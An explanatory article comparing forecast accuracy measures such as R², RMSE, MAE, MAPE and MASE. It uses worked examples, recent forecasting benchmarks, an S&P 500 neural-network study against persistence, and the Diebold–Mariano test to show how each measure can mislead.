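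$$MAE = \frac{21.1}{6} = 3.5, \qquad RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{78.5}{6}} = 3.6$$

A manager can compare an error of 3.5 units with the stock on the shelf, but can't do that with an R² of 0.981. Converting R² to RMSE also requires the standard deviation of the observations, $s_y$, because $RMSE = s_y\sqrt{1-R^2}$. An R² of 0.98 means an RMSE of 14% of the standard deviation, which could be 14 units or 14,000. R² and RMSE always rank models in the same order on the same data, but MAE can rank them differently.

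A single large miss raises RMSE more than MAE. If ten forecasts are each off by 4 units, MAE and RMSE are both 4. If one of the ten is off by 40 instead, MAE rises to 7.6 and RMSE to 13.2. That miss makes up 53% of the total absolute error and 92% of the total squared error. An electricity supplier might prefer RMSE, because one severe shortage can cost more than many small errors. But if the 40 comes from a typing mistake in the data, RMSE mostly reflects that mistake.

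Neither measure shows whether forecasts are too high or too low. The textbook chapter *Error measures* uses the mean error, the average of forecast minus outcome, to show this. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, reports this error separately for each series because forecasts that are too high in one region can cancel out forecasts that are too low in another.

An error in units also needs a comparison before anyone can call it small. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), the model's average RMSE on the S&P 500 was about 55 index points, statistically indistinguishable from that of persistence, which repeats the last value as the forecast. Even so, any forecast that stays near the last value often has a correlation above 0.99 with the actual index.

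### Why MAE rewards the median and RMSE the mean

Suppose a shop's sales of a spare part over ten weeks are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10 units. The median is 0 and the mean is 2.

| Forecast for every week | MAE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 2.0 | 3.7 | −0.41 |
| 2 (the mean) | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0 |

The forecast that the shop will never sell the part has the lower MAE. Raising a forecast slightly moves it closer to every outcome above it and, by the same amount, further from every outcome below it. MAE therefore falls as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above the forecast, so it is lowest at the median.

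For squared errors, the expected error of a forecast f is

$$E[(y-f)^2] = \text{variance of } y + (\text{mean of } y - f)^2$$

which is lowest when f is the mean. R² uses squared errors too, so it also rewards the mean. A model that forecasts the median perfectly can have a negative R² on skewed data, as the table shows. If the outcomes are symmetric around their centre, the mean and median coincide and this conflict disappears.

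### Series of different sizes

MAE and RMSE depend on the scale of the data, so an average over several series mostly reflects the largest series. In the pooling example, the forecasts are off by 2 units for the small store and by 100 for the large one, so the average MAE is 51. Removing the small store's errors would lower this average by 1, while reducing the large store's errors by a tenth would lower it by 5.

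A business may want the largest series to count most, since, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, those may be the series that matter most. If all the series have similar scales, they consider MAE and RMSE the best choice. If the scales differ, one option is to rank the models on each series and average the ranks, but ranks ignore the size of the errors. A model could have slightly smaller errors than its rivals on every series but one, a very large error on that one, and still rank first.

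### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value:

$$MAPE = \frac{100}{n}\sum_t \left|\frac{y_t - \hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|$$

For the six sales figures, the percentage errors are 23.2, 9.1, 6.2, 8.3, 4.8 and 2.4:

$$MAPE = \frac{54.0}{6} = 9.0\%$$

A percentage is easy to explain and lets a company compare products that sell in different quantities. R² can't replace it, because R² measures errors against the variation in sales, not the level of sales. But MAPE gives the most weight to periods with low actual values. The first month, when sales were only 15, accounts for 43% of the total above, though its error of 3.5 units was ordinary.

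This weighting becomes extreme as actual values approach zero. If 11 monthly forecasts are off by 5% and the twelfth forecast is 10 units when sales are 1, the twelfth error is 900% and the year's MAPE is 80%. If sales are 0, MAPE is undefined. Stephan Kolassa, a forecasting researcher, points out that some software drops such periods, which implies that forecasts don't matter when nothing is sold. Hewamalage and colleagues regularly came across machine-learning papers with inadequate evaluations, including some that applied MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1.

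Percentage errors also need a scale with a true zero. If the temperature is 10 °C and the forecast is 12 °C, the error is 20%. The same error is 7.2% in Fahrenheit (53.6 °F against 50 °F) and 0.7% in kelvin. R² is the same on all three scales.

### The pull towards low forecasts

If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have a percentage error of 50%. But the error of a forecast between zero and 100 can't exceed 100%, which it reaches at zero, while a forecast above 100 can have an error of any size. Swapping the forecast and the outcome also changes the percentage error. Forecasting 150 when the outcome is 100 is a 50% error, but forecasting 100 when the outcome is 150 is only a 33% error.

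A forecaster who wants a low MAPE should therefore aim low. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The expected percentage errors are

$$f = 100: \ \tfrac{1}{2}(100\% + 33\%) = 67\%, \qquad f = 50: \ \tfrac{1}{2}(0\% + 67\%) = 33\%$$

Forecasting 50 halves the MAPE, but a shop that orders 50 units runs 100 short half the time. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule: the forecast that minimises the expected MAPE is the median of the possible outcomes after each is weighted by one over its size. Here the weights of 50 and 150 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the weighted median is 50.

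Gneiting gave an extreme example of this, using a simulated asset whose value each day is the square of a normally distributed variable, with volatility that changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows the true process and forecasts the mean, an "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Here are their average errors over 100,000 days, with the percentage error given as a multiple of the actual value.

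| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |
| Best forecast for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The pessimist knows nothing but has lower absolute and percentage errors than the statistician. The statistician could easily get a lower absolute error than the pessimist by forecasting the median, which for this asset is 45.5% of the mean. The best forecast for percentage error is as close to zero as possible.

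Forecasting zero every time gives a MAPE of exactly 100%, provided no actual value is zero, so a higher MAPE deserves scrutiny. Synthefy's *MUSEval Leaderboard*, which ranks models by MAPE, lists exponential smoothing at 116.2%, even though the method has the lowest MAPE on 20 of the 83 datasets. If the 116.2% is an ordinary average of percentage errors, forecasting zero every time would have scored better.

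Gneiting also collected surveys of how businesses judge forecasts. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage errors, and at most 10% used squared errors.

### A small percentage on a high level

A low MAPE can be as uninformative as a high R². The flat demand series from earlier (96, 104, 100, 108, 92 and 100 units) has a MAPE of 4.0% when the forecast is always 100. Suppose a customer adds a standing order of 900 units a month, which the forecaster knows about. Demand is then 996, 1,004 and so on, and a constant forecast of 1,000 has a MAPE of 0.4%, although the errors in units are the same. R² is 0 in both cases.

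R² looks too good when a series has widely spread values, and MAPE looks too good when the values are far above zero. Share indices meet both conditions. If an index stands near 5,000 and typically moves by 40 points a day, a persistence forecast for the next day has a MAPE of about 0.8%. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that without a benchmark, nobody can tell whether a MAPE of 1% is high or low for a given series.

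### Symmetric and weighted percentages

The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value:

$$sMAPE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{200\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t| + |\hat{y}_t|}$$

Swapping forecast and outcome no longer changes the result. But for a fixed outcome of 100, the two errors of 50 units now count differently:

- a forecast of 150 scores 200 × 50/250 = 40%;
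- a forecast of 50 scores 200 × 50/150 = 67%.

So sMAPE penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily, which can favour a model that forecasts slightly too high. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) still describes it as treating positive and negative errors equally, but the arithmetic above shows that it doesn't. sMAPE also doesn't solve the problem of zeros. If the outcome is 0, every forecast above 0 gets the maximum error of 200%, whether the forecast is 0.1 or 1,000.

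The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is more robust because it adds up before it divides:

$$WAPE = \frac{\sum_t |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\sum_t |y_t|}$$

For the sales figures, WAPE is 21.1/338, or 6.3%, compared with a MAPE of 9.0%. The low first month no longer dominates. WAPE is undefined only if all the actual values are zero.

For a single series, WAPE is MAE divided by the average actual value, so the median also minimizes it. In the spare-part example, forecasting 0 gives a WAPE of 100% and forecasting the mean gives 120%. With several series, averaging their WAPEs can give a different result from pooling the errors and actual values first. The small store's WAPE is 20% and the large store's is 10%, so their average is 15%, but the pooled WAPE is 204/2,020, or 10.1%. *Phorecaster365* calls for both, because the average describes a typical series and the pooled figure describes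 the total volume.

### Errors relative to a simple forecast

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tried the usual measures on three real series, including monthly returns on Disney shares and sales of a lubricant. Many measures were infinite or undefined because the data contained zeros or repeated values, and sMAPE could be negative. Only the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which they proposed themselves, worked on all three series.

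MASE divides the errors on the test data by the average error of a persistence forecast on the training data. With training observations 1 to T and H test observations,

$$MASE = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

The six sales figures change by 22, 15, 7, 24 and 9 units from month to month, an average of 15.4. If the forecasts for months 7 and 8 are off by 8 and 6 units, then

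$$MASE = \frac{7}{15.4} = 0.45$$

The forecast errors are a little under half as large as the usual monthly change. MASE has no units, so a forecaster can average it over series with large and small values. It also works when the data include zeros or negative values. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) uses MASE as its only error measure because the paper compares many kinds of monthly series.

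The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) divides the average squared forecast error by the average squared change from one period to the next, then takes the square root. For the same two forecasts, the average squared error is 50 and the average squared monthly change is 283, so RMSSE is √(50/283), or 0.42. The fifth Makridakis competition used RMSSE for forecasts of Walmart sales. Daily sales of single products are often zero, so a measure based on absolute errors could favour forecasts of zero, as with the spare part.

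Scaled errors show when a forecast has a high R² only because the series moves slowly. For a first-order autoregression with ρ = 0.99, the best possible one-step forecast has an R² of 0.98 but an RMSSE of 0.997, hardly better than the RMSSE of 1 for a persistence forecast.

### Seasons, horizons and calm training periods

For seasonal data, the denominator of MASE usually contains the errors of the seasonal naive forecast, $|y_t - y_{t-m}|$, where m is the number of periods in a cycle. In the example of monthly temperatures that swing by 10 degrees with noise of 2, a model that predicts the cycle exactly has an RMSSE of about 0.43 when errors are scaled by the month-to-month change. The RMSSE rises to 0.71 when they are scaled by the change from the same month last year. If a paper reports a scaled error without giving m, readers can't tell which scale it used.

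A MASE below 1 means that the model's errors were smaller, on average, than the naive forecast's one-step errors on the training data. It does not prove that the model beat the naive forecast, though many people read it that way. Hyndman and Koehler likewise describe a value of 2 as errors about twice as large as those in-sample one-step errors. A model that forecasts further ahead has a harder task than the one-step forecast it is compared with. For a monthly random walk, even persistence, the best possible forecast, has an average MASE of about 2.4 over horizons of 1 to 12 months.

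MASE can also be misleading when the training period was unusually calm or turbulent. The table gives one example of each, with forecasts one month ahead.

| Training period | Average change, training | Average change, test | MAE of the model | MASE | MAE divided by that of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 20 | 15 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Turbulent | 20 | 2 | 3 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

On the test data, the model with a MASE of 7.5 has an error 25 per cent smaller than persistence, while the model with a MASE of 0.15 has an error 50 per cent larger. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate the case of a calm training period with a series that shifts just as the forecasts begin. The model's MASE is above 1 even though it beats the seasonal naive forecast on the test data.

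The last column avoids the problem by using the baseline's errors on the test data, as skill scores and Theil's U do. Hyndman and Koehler preferred the training data because a ratio of test errors needs several forecasts of the same series. With a single forecast, the baseline might be exactly right, and the ratio would be infinite.

A short training record makes the denominator unreliable. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares Google's TimesFM-3 with classical forecasting models, simulated monthly series with only 24 observations. Such series have only 12 year-on-year changes. In one scenario, the denominator varied from sample to sample by 33% of its average, compared with 9% for series of 200 observations. This variation had much less effect on comparisons between two models on the same series, because both models' errors are divided by the same number.

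*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) adds the statistical argument that MASE, unlike various other measures, fits the theory behind the Diebold–Mariano test of equal accuracy. The strongest practical complaint about MASE, which Hewamalage and colleagues repeat, is that a manager finds "0.45 of the average in-sample naive error" hard to use.

### Matching the measure to the forecast

Gneiting argues that it is not meaningful to ask for "a forecast" and choose the error measure afterwards. Either the forecaster should know the measure in advance, or the client should ask for a particular summary of the possible outcomes, such as their mean, and use a measure for which reporting that summary gives the lowest expected error.

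| Measure | Summary of the future with the best expected score |
|---|---|
| RMSE, RMSSE, R² | Mean |
| MAE, MASE, WAPE | Median |
| MAPE | A value below the median |

(For MASE this holds exactly within each series, since its denominator is fixed before the forecast. For WAPE it holds when the total of the actual values is roughly predictable.)

Kolassa drew a stricter conclusion in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the fourth Makridakis competition. As Hewamalage and colleagues summarize it, anyone who uses several measures should ask for a separate forecast of each value for each measure. The choice of measure also matters when fitting the methods. Hewamalage and colleagues had seen papers that compared methods on MAE after training only the new method to minimize absolute errors and all the others to minimize squared errors,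 which gives the new method an unfair advantage.

There is evidence that the choice of measure matters less than this theory suggests. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study by Koutsandreas and colleagues, found that measures differ only slightly, on average, in how they rank forecasting methods. Using one measure for fitting and another for evaluation also made little difference. On the web data in *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that keeps adding new data, the rankings of 12 models by RMSE and by MAPE have a correlation of 0.86, but the best model by each measure is only fourth by the other.

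Both findings are compatible with Gneiting's simulation. A much better method will usually win on any sensible measure, and over many fairly symmetric series the differences between mean and median are small. But forecasters often have to choose among the top few models, and the measure can decide which one wins when they are close or when the outcomes are heavily skewed, as with rare sales.

### Choosing by kind of series

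No measure works for every series. The table condenses the advice of Hewamalage and colleagues.

| Kind of series | Measures that work | Measures that mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steady level, well above zero | Nearly all | Those scaled by persistence errors, if the series jumps up and down every period |
| Seasonal | WAPE; MASE with a seasonal baseline | MAPE, which understates errors at the peaks |
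| Strong trend or random walk | MASE, RMSSE | WAPE |
| Sudden shift in level when forecasting begins | MAE, RMSE | MASE, RMSSE |
| Many zeros | RMSE, RMSSE | MAPE, sMAPE; also MAE, WAPE and MASE, which favour forecasts of zero |

The advice on seasonal series matters to electricity companies, for example. If demand peaks at 1,000 and falls to 200 at night, missing the peak by 100 and missing the trough by 20 are both 10% errors. They count equally in MAPE, although the peak determines how many power stations the company needs.

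Trends distort WAPE because it divides by the average level of the test period. An error of 10 units counts for less if sales rise steeply during the test, even if the forecast is no better. MASE divides by the average size of changes instead of the average level, so a trend affects it much less.

### What forecasting benchmarks report

Since about 2023, many researchers have built foundation models for time series, which learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks that combine data from many fields, so the error measures have to work across very different scales.

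*GIFT-Eval* (2024) covers 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length, and originally reported MAPE for single-value forecasts. The leaderboard later dropped MAPE, and its file history on Hugging Face records a "change to MASE and geometric mean to aggregate results". The leaderboard had 129 complete entries by 14 September 2026, according to *TW3Cast* (2026), which ranked them by MASE and by a measure of forecast ranges.

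Other recent benchmarks use MASE. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses it on 100 forecasting tasks and reports WAPE only in a supplement. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses it on 98 tasks with data that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never included. Hugging Face's *BOOM leaderboard* also has a column for MASE.

| Benchmark | Single-value forecasts | Forecasts of a range or distribution |
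|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval leaderboard | MASE | Weighted quantile loss |
| fev-bench | MASE | Scaled quantile loss |
| TIME | MASE | CRPS |
| BOOM | MASE | CRPS |
| LiveHouse-TS | RMSE, MAPE | CRPS |

R² is not among these measures, and the short test windows alone would make it a poor choice. Nearly 23,000 of the series in GIFT-Eval have a forecast length of six. When R² is calculated against the mean of six test values, it averages −0.33 for white noise even if the forecast is exactly the true mean.

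The measures in the last column judge forecasts that give a range of possible values. Quantile loss scores a forecast $\hat{y}^{(q)}$ that the outcome should stay below with probability q:

$$\text{loss} = 2\max\{\,q(y - \hat{y}^{(q)}),\ (1-q)(\hat{y}^{(q)} - y)\,\}$$

With q = 0.5 this is the absolute error, so the best forecast is the median. With q = 0.9 and a forecast of 120, the loss is 18 if the outcome is 130 and only 2 if it is 110, so the best forecast is a level that demand exceeds one time in ten. Shops often need that level to decide how much to stock. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores the whole forecast distribution at once.

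Most of these benchmarks then divide a model's score by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task. For a single series, this cancels the training-period denominator in MASE, so a calm training period no longer distorts the result. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a newer benchmark, averages MASE over many samples before dividing, so samples with a calm history still count for more.

The benchmarks combine these ratios across tasks by taking their geometric mean. If a model has half the baseline's error on one task and twice its error on another, the geometric mean is 1, while the ordinary average would be 1.25. A near-zero error on one task could bring the geometric mean close to zero, so Shchur and colleagues keep each ratio between 0.01 and 100. Their skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean. Because it uses absolute errors, it is not directly comparable with skill in squared errors.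 If every error is 30% smaller than the baseline's, skill is 0.30 on their scale and 0.51 in squared errors.

On the TIME benchmark, the scaled errors of the forecasting model in *t0* (2026) are about a third smaller than those of the seasonal naive forecast, with a ratio of 0.685 for the model's first version and 0.665 for its second. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a general model for tabular data, with no special training on time series, came sixth of 29 methods on fev-bench.

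A good MASE still doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM 2.5 forecast that has a MASE of 0.662 but misses all the distinct spikes in the series. They found that models tend to produce nearly flat lines for highly variable series, and that these lines can score competitively on both MASE and CRPS. Because the scores alone don't show whether a model has learned the pattern or is only predicting a safe middle value, they recommend plotting the forecasts as well.

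R² is still common outside these benchmarks. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) reports it alongside RMSE and MAPE, with RMSE as the main measure. The paper recommends R² for comparing datasets of different magnitudes because it has no units. But R² also depends on how much demand varies in each dataset.

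## Reading the measures together

The same forecasts can look excellent on one measure and poor on another. Applying the main measures to forecasts of one artificial series shows what a reader misses by looking at only one or two.

### One series, several measures

A series rises by 10 units a month, from 10 to 100 over ten training months and from 110 to 340 over 24 test months. A model forecasts each test month one month ahead and always misses by 15 units. The test values have a mean of 225 and an SST of 115,000, and the model's SSE is 24 × 15², or 5,400. So

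$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{5{,}400}{115{,}000} = 0.953$$

The table compares the model with a persistence forecast, which is always 10 units too low, and with a forecast that adds the last monthly change to the last value.

| Measure | Model | Persistence | Last value plus last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.953 | 0.979 | 1 |
| RMSE and MAE | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| MAPE | 7.4% | 5.0% | 0% |
| MASE | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
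| Skill over persistence | −1.25 | 0 | 1 |

Repeating the last value would have been better than using the model, but only the comparison with persistence shows this. The model's R² of 0.953 and MAPE of 7.4% would satisfy many readers, and its RMSE shows that a planner has to allow for errors of 15 units. R² does rank the two forecasts correctly, but the model's 0.953 looks almost the same as persistence's 0.979, even though the model's squared errors are 2.25 times as large.

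Persistence is also a weak baseline here, because a forecast that continued the steady rise would have had no errors. A model that missed by 5 units every month would still score well, with an R² of 0.995, a MASE of 0.5 and a skill of 0.75.

If the model is 15 units too low every month, adding 15 to each forecast removes the error. If it is 15 too high one month and 15 too low the next, no constant correction helps. The scores in the table are the same in both cases, but the mean error is −15 in the first and 0 in the second.

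A fall in MAPE can also make a model look more accurate when it has not improved. MAPE falls from 9.5% in the first test year to 5.3% in the second only because the series has risen. R² is 0.81 in each year and 0.953 over both years together.

The forecast horizon matters even more. Suppose the forecaster had to make all 24 forecasts at the end of the training period. Persistence would forecast 100 for every month, and its error would grow from 10 units to 240, giving an RMSE of 143. A model that still missed by 15 units would have a skill of 0.99 instead of −1.25. Its R², RMSE, MAPE and MASE would not change, because none of them uses the baseline's errors at the forecast horizon.

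Even the skill of 0.99 should be interpreted with care. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that when a series has a strong trend, a mean or persistence forecast made from one fixed date has very large errors, so a model's errors look small by comparison. In this example, adding 10 units for each month ahead would have given a perfect forecast.

### Neural networks against persistence on the S&P 500

Hari Sitaula and Joseph Opitz made a similar comparison on real data in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*. They forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, using data from January 2006 to July 2025. They fitted and tuned their models on the first 80% of the data and tested them on the last 966 trading days, starting in September 2021.

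The models had nine inputs: the latest close, three indicators that traders calculate from past prices, and five economic series (expected market volatility, the value of the dollar, the federal funds rate, unemployment and consumer sentiment).

Sitaula and Opitz tested five linear regressions and 24 neural networks. Twelve of the networks were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), and 12 were plain recurrent neural networks (RNNs), a simpler design that also reads a sequence one step at a time. A network's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers it starts from, so they trained each one 30 times and averaged the results. The table shows the model they selected from each type. The last column is calculated from the RMSEs.

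| Model | RMSE (index points) | MAPE | Correlation | Skill over persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | 0.82% | 0.9973 | 0 |
| Linear regression (lasso) | 54.63 | 0.86% | 0.9971 | −0.06 |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.84% | 0.9972 | −0.03 |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.85% | 0.9971 | −0.05 |
| RNN, one layer | 56.27 | 0.88% | 0.9970 | −0.12 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | 0.84% | 0.9972 | −0.03 |

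No model in any family beat persistence on average. The three-layer RNN came closest. (The paper's text also gives its RMSE as 54.62, which would put it further behind.)

As Sitaula and Opitz point out, the correlations are all so high that they barely separate the models. R² would not separate them any better. For persistence, which repeats the last close, R² is practically the squared correlation, 0.995, because the only bias is the index's small average daily rise. The RMSEs imply an R² of about 0.994 for every other model in the table. That figure alone would not show that the one-layer RNN's squared errors were 12% larger than those of persistence.

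The inputs may have given the models a slight advantage. Sitaula and Opitz assigned each monthly figure to every day of the month it describes, so the models may have had March's unemployment rate at the start of March, weeks before its publication in April.

The results cover one index, one test period and one horizon, so they don't show that neural networks can't forecast financial series. The networks also had to predict the level of an index that rose well above its range in the training data. Sitaula and Opitz suggest forecasting returns or volatility instead.

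### How published results come to look better

Other researchers have reported large improvements from deep learning on this task. Sitaula and Opitz attribute much of this to three practices:

- smoothing the index before testing, which removes daily noise that the model would otherwise have to predict and can lower RMSE by 10 to 20 points;
- reporting only the best of many training runs, which can lower it by another 1 to 3 points;
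- leaving out persistence, so that readers have nothing to compare the result with.

Together, these can turn an RMSE of about 55 into one of about 34. The 34 measures the distance to a smoothed series that nobody can trade, so being more than a third below persistence's 53 does not show a better forecast. Smoothing the whole series before splitting it is also a form of data leakage, as Hewamalage and colleagues note, because information from the test period can reach the training data.

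Sitaula and Opitz trained six versions of a one-layer RNN 30 times each, and the average RMSE of each version was between 56 and 59. The best of the 180 runs had an RMSE of 52.99, just below that of the persistence forecast. Reporting only this run could have misled readers into thinking that the RNNs generally beat persistence.

Charts would not have exposed the problem, since the forecasts follow the index closely. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that a persistence forecast is a copy of the series shifted by one period. People see the short horizontal distance between the two lines, but the forecast error is the vertical distance. They add that the opposite mistake, rejecting a good forecast because it looks wrong, is also common. A persistence forecast made from one fixed date is a flat line, which looks unrealistic even when it is the best possible forecast.

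### The Diebold–Mariano test

A difference of less than one index point in RMSE could be chance. The Diebold–Mariano test, which *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) calls probably the most common tool for checking this, starts from the difference between two forecasts' squared errors in each period:

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$$

In the 24-month example, with the model as forecast 1 and persistence as forecast 2, this is 225 − 100 = 125 every month. In real data it varies, and its average $\bar{d}$ could differ from zero by luck. The test divides $\bar{d}$ by its standard error:

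$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of forecasts, h is the horizon, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\hat\gamma_k$ is its covariance with its own value k periods earlier. The covariances are necessary because forecasts several periods ahead overlap. A shock in June affects the error of every forecast made before June for June or later. In large samples, a value of DM beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

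In small samples the test rejects too often, so many researchers multiply DM by a correction factor:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

They then compare the result with a t-distribution. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies this version to forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation because a lower RMSE alone does not establish that a model is more accurate. The factor is 0.52 for 24 forecasts made 12 months ahead, which roughly halves the statistic, but it makes almost no difference for 966 forecasts made one day ahead.

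Sitaula and Opitz ran the test on two ensembles, each of which averages the forecasts of ten separately trained copies of a network. A positive difference means persistence was more accurate.

| Ensemble | RMSE | Average difference in squared error | DM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 53.90 | +79.5 | 1.35 | 0.18 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.71 | +58.5 | 1.15 | 0.25 |

If the LSTM ensemble and persistence were equally accurate in the long run, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The test therefore does not reject equal accuracy for either ensemble.

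This does not prove that the forecasts are equally accurate. The standard error implied by the LSTM's figures is about 59, which gives a 95% interval of −36 to +195 for the difference in squared error. The ensemble's long-run RMSE could therefore be anywhere from 52.8, slightly better than persistence at 53.16, to 55.0, which is clearly worse. The interval rules out a large advantage for the ensemble, since even its favourable end is a reduction in squared error of only about 1%.

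Sitaula and Opitz also conclude that the test period is too short to distinguish the forecasts statistically. If the true difference were 79.5, a test would need about 4,200 trading days, or more than 16 years, to detect it four times out of five.

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* recommends two one-sided tests instead of one two-sided test, because they show which forecast the evidence favours. For the LSTM ensemble, the p-value is about 0.09 for the hypothesis that persistence is better and 0.91 for the hypothesis that the ensemble is better.

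### When the test itself misleads

The test assumes that the differences $d_t$ are at most weakly autocorrelated, which is often false when one of the forecasts is a simple baseline. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, compared an autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the official target. The constant was less accurate at short horizons, yet the test did not reject equal accuracy.

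This is because inflation can stay far from 2% for years. The constant forecast then misses in the same direction month after month, so three years of monthly errors may contain little more information than a few independent observations. Coroneo and Iacone point out that, perversely, a good forecast can be less likely to pass the test against a poor baseline than against one that is nearly as good. When the autocorrelation is even stronger, the test instead often finds a difference where none exists. They suggest first testing the differences for a unit root (random-walk behaviour).

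The mean is a baseline of this kind for any series that trends or moves slowly. Testing a model against the mean may therefore give an unreliable p-value as well as a misleadingly high R². Persistence is a safer baseline for a share index, because daily changes are almost uncorrelated. But large errors still cluster in turbulent periods, and the standard formula includes no covariances for one-day forecasts. If the differences between the ensembles and persistence were positively autocorrelated, the true interval would be wider than the one calculated above.

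### Common combinations of scores

The table gives four combinations that often confuse readers, each with an example.

| Combination | Example | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High R², no skill | R² of 0.953, skill of −1.25 over persistence | The series moved a long way during the test; the simple forecast is better |
| High R², large errors in units | R² of 0.98, RMSE of 141 units, standard deviation of 1,000 | The data vary widely; the errors may still be too costly |
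| Low R², positive skill | R² of 0.09, skill of 0.35 over persistence | Most of the movement is unpredictable; the model captures a little of it |
| Low MAPE, large errors in units | MAPE of 1%, average error of 100 units, demand near 10,000 | The percentage is small because the level is high |

A model with a high R² and large unit errors may still be the best available if it also clearly outperforms strong baselines. The business then has to plan for errors of 141 units by holding more stock or spare capacity.

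The forecast in the third row has a low R², but it is the best possible forecast of a stationary first-order autoregression with an autocorrelation of 0.3. Persistence has an R² of −0.4 on such a series, so the skill of 0.35 against persistence makes the forecast look better than it is. Its skill against the mean is only 0.09. That may still be valuable, as it would be for stock returns, where even an R² below 1% can be profitable.

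A low R² can also occur because the values vary little during the test period. In the Los Angeles air-quality forecasts, for example, the month with the smallest errors had the lowest R². The forecast error, measured in the same units as the data, shows whether this has happened.

The 100 units in the last row are most useful when compared with the business's margin for error. For example, a bakery with 50 spare loaves will often run out, whatever the percentage.

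### The case for R² as the standard measure

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, recommend R² as the standard measure for regression in any scientific field. They argue that a single value of MAE, RMSE or MAPE is a poor guide to a model's quality because these measures have no upper limit. An RMSE of 0.7 could come from an excellent model or a terrible one, whereas they say an R² of 0.8 clearly indicates a very good model whatever the range and distribution of the data.

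*OLR-WA Online Regression with Weighted Average* (2023), which presents a method for updating a regression as new data arrive, cites this advice as the reason for using R² as its evaluation measure.

Chicco and colleagues are right that an RMSE means little without context. They also give good examples of failures that show up in R² but not in sMAPE. In one, the actual values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts 1 every time. R² is −0.35, which correctly shows that predicting the mean would have done better, but sMAPE is only 24% on a scale that runs to 200%.

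Another of their examples resembles forecasting. They placed 20 points close to a straight line and fitted a polynomial that passes exactly through the first ten. On those ten points, R² is higher for the polynomial (1) than for the correct line (0.92). On all 20 points, R² is 0.96 for the line and about −46 billion for the polynomial. R² therefore reveals the polynomial's failure only when the later points are included.

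The comparison with RMSE is weaker because, as Chicco and colleagues explain, R², MSE and RMSE always rank models in the same order on the same data. Yet when these three of the six measures gave the same ranking of three models of hepatitis patients, Chicco and colleagues took this as a sign that R² was the most informative, even though the three rankings had to match.

sMAPE is also unusually ill-suited to the hepatitis data. Healthy people made up 87.8% of the sample. If they were coded as 0, any nonzero prediction for them would have the maximum error, which is 2 on the scale used. These errors alone could contribute up to 1.76 (0.878 × 2) to the random forest's average sMAPE of 1.81, and the random forest was the best model by R².

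For trending series, the main difficulty is the claim that a high R² indicates a good model whatever the distribution of the data. Both real datasets in the paper are patient records, which Chicco and colleagues shuffled before choosing 20% at random for testing. The order of the patients has no meaning, so predicting each patient's outcome from the previous patient's would be pointless. The mean is a natural baseline for these data, and R² is a sensible summary.

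Time order changes this, as one of the paper's examples can illustrate. The actual values are the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model predicts 95 of them perfectly but predicts 0 for the other five (1, 6, 11, 16 and 21), and its R² is 0.990. If the values were from 100 successive months, persistence would be off by 1 every month and have an R² of 0.999. The model's mean squared error would be more than eight times that of persistence.

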